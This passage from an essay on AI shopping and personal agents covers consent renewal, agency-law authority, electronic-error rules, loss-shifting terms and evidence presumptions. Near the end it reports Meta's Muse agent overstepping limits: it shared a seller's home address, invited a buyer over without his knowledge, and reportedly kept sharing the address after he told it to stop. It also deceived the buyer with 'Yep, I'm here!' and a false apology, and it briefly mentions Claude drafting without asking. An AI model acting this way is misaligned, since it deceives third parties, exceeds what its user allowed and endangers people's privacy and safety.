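Consent can also become outdated. A user may connect an agent to her bank account for one tax return and then forget about it. Asking her again from time to time could help, but it risks the same fatigue as approval prompts. Jenkins and colleagues cite cookie banners, which users have come to click through out of habit instead of giving informed consent.

The three usual ways to renew consent differ in how often they interrupt people and in what happens if nobody answers. Suppose a user has connected ten services to an agent:

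| Method | Interruptions a year | If she ignores them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each permission expires monthly | 120 questions | Access ends | She learns to click "renew" |
| Each permission expires yearly | 10 questions | Access ends | A forgotten permission can last a year |
| Fresh question when the use changes | Perhaps 3 questions | The new use doesn't start | The company decides what counts as a change |
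| Quarterly reminder covering all ten | 4 notices | Access continues | She may never read them |

Monthly expiry may be among the least protective rules, even though it looks like the most protective. A user with ten connected services would get 120 nearly identical questions a year, enough to make almost anyone approve without reading. Monthly expiry can also stop a job halfway through. A better rule is to end a permission after, say, 90 days without use. If the user relies on only four of her services, the other six lapse without a prompt, including the bank connection she has forgotten, and she is asked again only if she goes back to one of them.

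A fresh question is worth more of her attention because it tells her something new. It should describe only what has changed, such as "Your agent can now send email as well as read it. Allow this?" But a company that wants a yes has a reason to decide that nothing has changed. GitHub's notice, for example, allows the list of products covered by its training policy to grow. A firm rule would help, such as requiring the company to ask again whenever it adds a new kind of data, a new recipient or a new purpose, and whenever an agent becomes able to take a new kind of action.

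Jenkins and colleagues describe a version of this for agents, where the agent learns what the user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. They don't specify how large a departure should trigger a question. For Ana's booking, the agent should ask about a larger deposit but probably not about a different restaurant at a similar price.

Reminders are the weakest of the three for an agent, because ignoring one leaves the permission in place, and some will end up in a spam folder, as Tile's email did. They could be more useful for training data if the company timed them by its training runs instead of the calendar. A notice sent on the anniversary of sign-up may arrive a week after a run has started. If the company sent a notice two weeks before the run saying "We start training on 1 June, and 212 of your chats would be included", the user could still opt out in time to keep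 all of those chats out of it.

The table shows how often users would be interrupted, but finding out how quickly they stop reading at each rate would take an experiment. A company could randomly assign users to different schedules and, after six months, send everyone one renewal request that asks for more than before, such as permission to send email as well as read it. It could then ask users what was new. The share on each schedule who answered correctly would show how much attention they were still paying.

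## Deciding who bears the loss when an agent errs

Ana pressed "stop" at 18:06, and six minutes later the booking company's agent paid a £40 deposit for a table she no longer wanted. The loss could fall on Ana, the restaurant, the booking company, or the company that supplied her own agent. Courts have long handled similar disputes over deals made by human assistants and brokers. In agency law, the principal gives the instructions, the agent carries them out, and the agent's authority determines which deals bind the principal.

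### Three kinds of authority

Express authority comes from what the principal says. For example, "Buy me one mug for under $20" authorises that purchase. The other two kinds are default rules for what the principal left out.

Implied authority covers the gaps in an instruction. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. At 3 p.m., a manager hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant chooses FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant has implied authority if a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed that the manager would agree, which is probably true here. If the manager had set a limit of $100, the assistant would have lacked that authority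 and would owe the extra $50, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Suppose a company gives someone the title "VP of Operations", a business card and a supply of order forms. If that person places a large order, the supplier can usually hold the company to it, even if the company had privately forbidden the order. The company bears the risk because it created the impression that the person had authority to place the order.

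The two defaults have different altering rules. A principal can narrow implied authority by telling the agent about the limit, but can narrow apparent authority only by telling the outsider. A spending limit in an agent's settings therefore doesn't narrow apparent authority, because the shop never sees it. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a possible remedy under the EU's digital identity rules. An agent could carry an electronic certificate stating that it may spend up to €100 for a named person, and the shop could check it before accepting the order. The system is still being introduced, so most shops can't yet check these certificates.

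### When the agent is software

When a human agent exceeds their authority, the agent can be made to bear the loss. The principal can recover any overspend from the agent. If the deal doesn't bind the principal, the seller can sue the agent, who in effect guarantees having the authority to make it. Software has no money and can't be sued, so the whole loss stays with the user or the seller unless the law puts a company in the human agent's place.

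Companies may resist bearing the loss. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series on agents that shop, Greenwood and Stern mention that a provider might argue that users take all the actions themselves and the agent merely supplies access and infrastructure.

A test based on what the agent believed is also hard to apply to software. In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI system's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, so a court wouldn't need to find out what the software "meant". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes their principle that nobody should obtain "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one. Under this approach, the courier choice has the same result whether a person or a program made it. So does an order for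 100 mugs placed for someone who asked for one, since no sensible assistant could have thought she wanted 100.

Kolt also discusses how agency law could backfire. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. That is usually the provider, which has the test results and can change the design. The answer could differ if a large business customer had switched off the safeguards, or if the provider were a start-up with no money.

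Desai and Riedl are less worried. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and they argue that existing online shopping systems already prevent many of them. A shop's software checks the buyer's identity and ability to pay, and a card company can often reverse a bad purchase. This argument is convincing for the million-dollar mistakes that some scholars have imagined, because the card would be declined, but less convincing for a $1,500 order, which fits within many people's credit limits.

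### The electronic-error rule

Under section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can undo the result if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report it, return or destroy any goods she received as instructed, and not have benefited from them. Stern and Greenwood count this model law as in force in 49 states.

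Suppose a woman buying a mug types "100" instead of "1" at a shop's checkout, and the shop charges her without showing her the order again. Under section 10, she can send the mugs back and owe nothing. Section 10 would not help her if the shop had shown her "100 mugs, $1,500" with a button to go back.

The rule works like a penalty default because the shop designs the checkout and loses the sale if the design is bad. The rule is mandatory in that the parties may not change it by contract. But the shop can avoid its effect by adding a review page, which gives the customer the information she needs while she can still act on it.

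Whether the rule covers a mistake by the customer's own agent is much less clear. Its text refers to an error an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a customer asks for one mug and her agent orders 100, she has made no error. Stern and Greenwood nevertheless read the rule as letting users reverse a purchase when their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the mistake. This reading seems to treat the agent as belonging to the company that provides it, which is reasonable for a service the company runs on its own computers. But then the customer has dealt with the provider's system, not the shop's, and it is harder to see why the shop should refund her.

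The same act supports a better argument against the shop, because it lets electronic agents form contracts even when no person has reviewed their actions. If her agent's click counts as hers when the shop wants to enforce the sale, its error should arguably count as hers when she wants to undo it. Even if a court accepted this, the shop might reply that it showed a review page and that the agent pressed "confirm". The page gave the program an opportunity to correct the order, though a program already trying to buy 100 mugs would probably confirm that number. Stern and Greenwood call the practical effect of these provisions "largely untested".

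As a fallback, the ordinary law of mistake can release a buyer who was wrong about a basic assumption if the mistake seriously harmed her, she didn't bear the risk of it, and either the seller had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the French hotel a note mentioning the Texas conference, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake. A mug shop that often takes bulk orders from offices might have no reason to know that an agent's bulk order was a mistake. A court could also decide that people who use shopping agents accept the risk of such mistakes, particularly if the provider's terms warned them.

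### A hundred mugs

Adding a price to Stern and Greenwood's mug example shows how the choice of who pays affects the agent's design. If mugs cost $15 each, an agent that buys 100 instead of one spends $1,485 too much. If this happens once in 1,000 purchases, the expected loss is about $1.49 per purchase. A confirmation step that costs $0.10, counting the user's time, and catches 60% of the errors would prevent about $0.89 of loss per purchase, a net gain of $0.79.

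The step is worthwhile even if users are careless, because it breaks even if it catches just 7% of errors. That is about half the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. It is unclear whether anyone will install it.

| The loss falls on | What the step saves that party | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The user | $0.89 | She wants it, but the provider controls the design and saves nothing |
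| The provider | $0.89 | The provider installs it |
| The seller, which can't resell the mugs | $0.89 | The seller wants it, but may only be able to ask the agent |
| The seller, which takes returns at a cost of $150 | $0.09 | The seller doesn't install it |

When the user bears the loss, the provider would still add a confirmation step if customers chose their agents by how rarely they make mistakes. But a customer who has made 40 purchases without trouble can't tell whether an agent errs once in 1,000 purchases or once in 100,000, so the agent without the step just looks quicker to her.

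The last row shows that $1,485 can overstate the harm. If the shop takes the mugs back and resells them, the only loss is postage and handling. At $150 per mistake, that loss averages $0.15 per purchase, and spending $0.10 on confirmation to save $0.09 makes no sense for the seller or anyone else. In that case, cheap returns are a better remedy than more questions. Confirming every purchase is worthwhile only if each mistake costs more than about $167 to put right.

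Asking for confirmation becomes worthwhile, even when returns are easy, if the agent asks only about unusual orders, such as a household order for 100 mugs. These are perhaps one in 50 orders, so the cost averages $0.002 per purchase. A provider that bears the loss has good reason to work out which orders are unusual.

Making the provider pay for everything could encourage careless instructions, because a user who risks nothing has no reason to specify the size, colour or number. One solution is to have her bear a small part of the loss, say the first $50. The provider would still save about $0.86 per purchase from the confirmation step, and the user would still have a reason to specify how many she wants.

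### Terms of service that shift the loss

A provider can try to avoid liability by stating in its terms that users are responsible for whatever the agent buys. Stern and Greenwood found that many language model suppliers similarly place a great deal of liability on the companies that build shopping agents with their models. Some contracts require the builder to cover the supplier's losses, with no upper limit for certain claims, but don't require the supplier to cover the builder's. A small start-up could therefore have to pay for a fault in a model it can't inspect. By Kolt's standard that is a poor result, since the start-up has little ability to prevent the harm and few resources to repair it.

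Ordinary users have even less influence over the terms. Boyack, in *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*, argues that the law should distinguish deciding to do business with a company from agreeing to all of its standard terms. Boyack calls terms constructive if they make the transaction work. For a shopping agent, these might include permission to use the customer's card and a description of what the agent can do. Destructive terms only take away rights the customer would otherwise have, such as a claim for losses the company carelessly caused. Boyack would enforce constructive terms and disregard destructive ones, so customers would keep their default legal rights.

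Nobody picks a shopping agent because its terms exclude liability, so Boyack considers the ordinary legal rules a better guess at what customers want than the company's terms. Existing protections against unfair terms are also weak. Boyack cites a study of North Carolina cases that found a 3.37% success rate for claims that a term was unconscionable, meaning shockingly unfair.

In the mugs example, the customer gains when the provider bears more of the losses, even if she pays for them through higher prices, as a defender of the terms would argue. A provider that installs the confirmation step and pays for the remaining mistakes spends about $0.69 per purchase. If it passes all of that on to her, she pays $0.69 to avoid an expected loss of $1.49.

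A fairer criticism is that people don't benefit equally. Someone who uses an agent only to buy $5 notebooks would help pay for mistakes in other people's orders for televisions. A charge that rises with the size of the purchase would fix most of this. Boyack's two kinds of term will also sometimes be hard to tell apart. "The agent may accept substitutes" is useful when a shop runs out of a brand of flour, but a provider could cite the same words to defend a purchase the customer never wanted.

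### What the statutes settle

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The act targets the excuse that Kate Crawford called accountability laundering. But the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The act therefore doesn't decide who pays for the mugs. The user still needs a legal claim against the provider, and the provider can still point to its terms.

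The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, which is the result Boyack wants.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, though, including injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. If Nick Davidov's family had lived under the directive and lost their photographs for good, they might have had a claim. A purely financial loss such as 99 unwanted mugs doesn't count, and neither does a breach of privacy by itself.

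Payment law protects people against transactions they didn't authorise, but it may not cover an agent's mistakes. American credit card holders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use, although a use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives an agent her card to shop with has probably given it at least apparent authority. Similarly, under the American debit card rules, a customer who gives someone else her card is generally responsible for what that person does with it until she tells the bank to stop accepting it from them. Those rules refer to a "person", so a court would have to decide how they apply to software.

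Riedl and Desai expect card companies to reverse many mistaken purchases anyway through chargebacks. Most disputes may end that way, but a shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has good grounds to contest the chargeback. Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, adds that this protection is lost if agents pay with stablecoins, digital currencies whose transfers are irreversible.

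The payment method can also prevent the mistake. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, pays with a new card number for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026). If a provider issued a card for one mug with a $25 limit, the order for 100 would fail at checkout without anyone reading a prompt.

### A presumption about records

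Many disputes will depend on what the user approved, and the provider usually holds the evidence in its logs. If a user says that she asked for one mug and never saw a confirmation, she will find it difficult to prove that none appeared, particularly if the conversation is long or the software has condensed it.

A penalty default for evidence would treat an agent's action as unauthorised unless the provider could produce a record that the user had specifically approved it. The rule would apply only between the user and the provider. The mug shop could still keep the payment if the agent had apparent authority to buy, and the provider would reimburse the user.

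The idea has precedents. When an American cardholder disputes a charge as unauthorised, the card issuer has to prove that it was authorised. In the EU, a bank's record that someone used a card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

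The rule needs a definition of "specific", or a provider could satisfy it with a sentence in its terms saying that the user approves everything. A useful record would show the action, the amount, the recipient, what was on the screen, and how the user answered. In the mugs case:

- If the record shows "Buy 1 mug for $15?" and a yes, the provider owes her $1,485, less whatever she gets back by returning the mugs.
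- If it shows "Buy 100 mugs for $1,500?" and a yes, she bears the loss.
- If she had set a standing permission for household goods up to $50, it covers one mug but not the order for 100.
- If there is no record, the provider pays.

The record should show what the software did, because the model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence. Kolt notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. For example, when Claude created a draft without asking Michael and Roesner, the browser's log was better evidence than Claude's explanation.

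Providers will object to the cost. Storing a few lines of text for each purchase costs very little, and these records also protect the provider if a customer who approved the 100 mugs later regrets it. Defending claims costs more than keeping records. Greenwood and Stern suggest insurance for mistaken transactions, which could help small providers, though an insurer would probably want to see records too.

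A more serious problem is that providers might ask about everything to collect approvals. Tired users would click through the extra prompts, so their approvals would prove very little. The presumption should therefore apply only to actions with serious consequences, such as spending above a set amount, revealing private information, or deleting something permanently. It could also exempt any action the user can reverse for free within, say, 30 days. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week and five of them fall under the rule. The provider gains nothing by asking about the other 195, and a sensible standing permission could cover some of the five.

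Records can also become a form of surveillance. A complete log of an agent's work might include a user's medical appointments, messages and movements. Kolt describes proposals that go well beyond receipts, including real-time monitoring of agents, but the presumption doesn't require that much. The provider could send the user a receipt when she approves an action, keep its own copy until the period for disputes ends, and then delete it. Her copy would make it hard for the provider to alter the record later. Greenwood and Stern suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. In principle, a provider could use one to show that an approval covered a purchase without revealing what the user bought. For most household purchases, it would be simpler for the provider to delete its copy of the receipt on time.

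Some users will lie about whether they approved an order. One might delete the receipt and hope that the provider has lost its copy. Requiring her to return the goods, as the electronic-error rule does, would remove most of the profit from lying about an item like a mug. It wouldn't work for a concert ticket she has already used, so the provider would need to keep better records of purchases that people can't return.

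### People who never agreed to anything

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived that night, Muse told him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Muse did all this without Robb's knowledge, as Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*.

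The buyer, Usman, had brought his wife and daughter. He waited for 20 minutes, gave up, and an hour later received an apology claiming that the seller "got tied up". He believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

What Robb had authorised is disputed. He had entered his address as the pickup location but said he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing message setting let Muse arrange the pickup, but Robb expected it to ask him again before a visit. While Meta was still investigating, Sood wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Meta's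 David Singleton said that in other similar complaints Muse had followed users' direct instructions, according to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian's report.

Agency law helps to separate Muse's actions. Robb had expressly authorised Muse to answer buyers. He had also given it a pickup address, and a human helper might reasonably have concluded that a buyer who had agreed a price should have it. Meta can therefore argue that Muse had implied authority to share the address. It has hardly any argument that Muse had authority to invite someone over without checking that Robb would be there, and none that it had authority to say he was at home. Usman could rely on apparent authority for the sale itself, because everything came from Robb's own account.

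Under the record-keeping presumption, Meta would have to produce a record of Robb approving the release of the address. A general permission to reply to messages would not be specific enough. PPC Land says Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money, but sharing a home address in a Marketplace message is neither. A list of serious actions should include revealing where someone lives.

Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports Robb's claim that he later told Muse to stop sharing the address, tested it with friends, and saw the address go out again. If so, the new disclosure went against his express refusal and can't be explained by a gap in his instructions.

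Robb had at least chosen to try the agent, but Usman never saw a settings page or knew that there was an agent. Usman didn't agree to Meta's terms with Robb, so they can't take away any rights he has, and any claim the law gives him survives without Boyack's reform. But few people would sue over a wasted evening. If an agent wastes a buyer's evening once in 1,000 sales, and the evening is worth $50, the expected loss is $0.05 per sale. A seller deciding whether to add a $0.10 check would ignore that loss because it falls on somebody else, and so would a provider that pleases its users.

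Riedl and Desai argue that developers should train agents to disclose that they are AI systems and whom they represent. The line "I'm an AI assistant answering for Matt" would have been enough to make Usman ask whether Matt would be in. The user shouldn't be able to switch this disclosure off, because it protects the person the agent is talking to. For the same reason, the user shouldn't be able to switch off a ban on claiming that someone is at home when the agent doesn't know.

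The people affected may not be part of the conversation. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that Muse worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address. The relatives had not connected any accounts. Sataua observes that agents perform better the more they know about a user and perhaps the user's friends, family and colleagues, so providers have reason to collect such details.

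A home address usually belongs to several people. If Robb had shared his flat with someone hiding from a violent former partner, his approval would not have protected her, however specific the record. The agent could add "Does anyone else live here who would mind?" to its confirmation prompt, but he might not know the answer. In most sales, an agent can avoid the problem by suggesting a café or station entrance as the meeting place, and giving out the address only when the buyer can't collect the item anywhere else.
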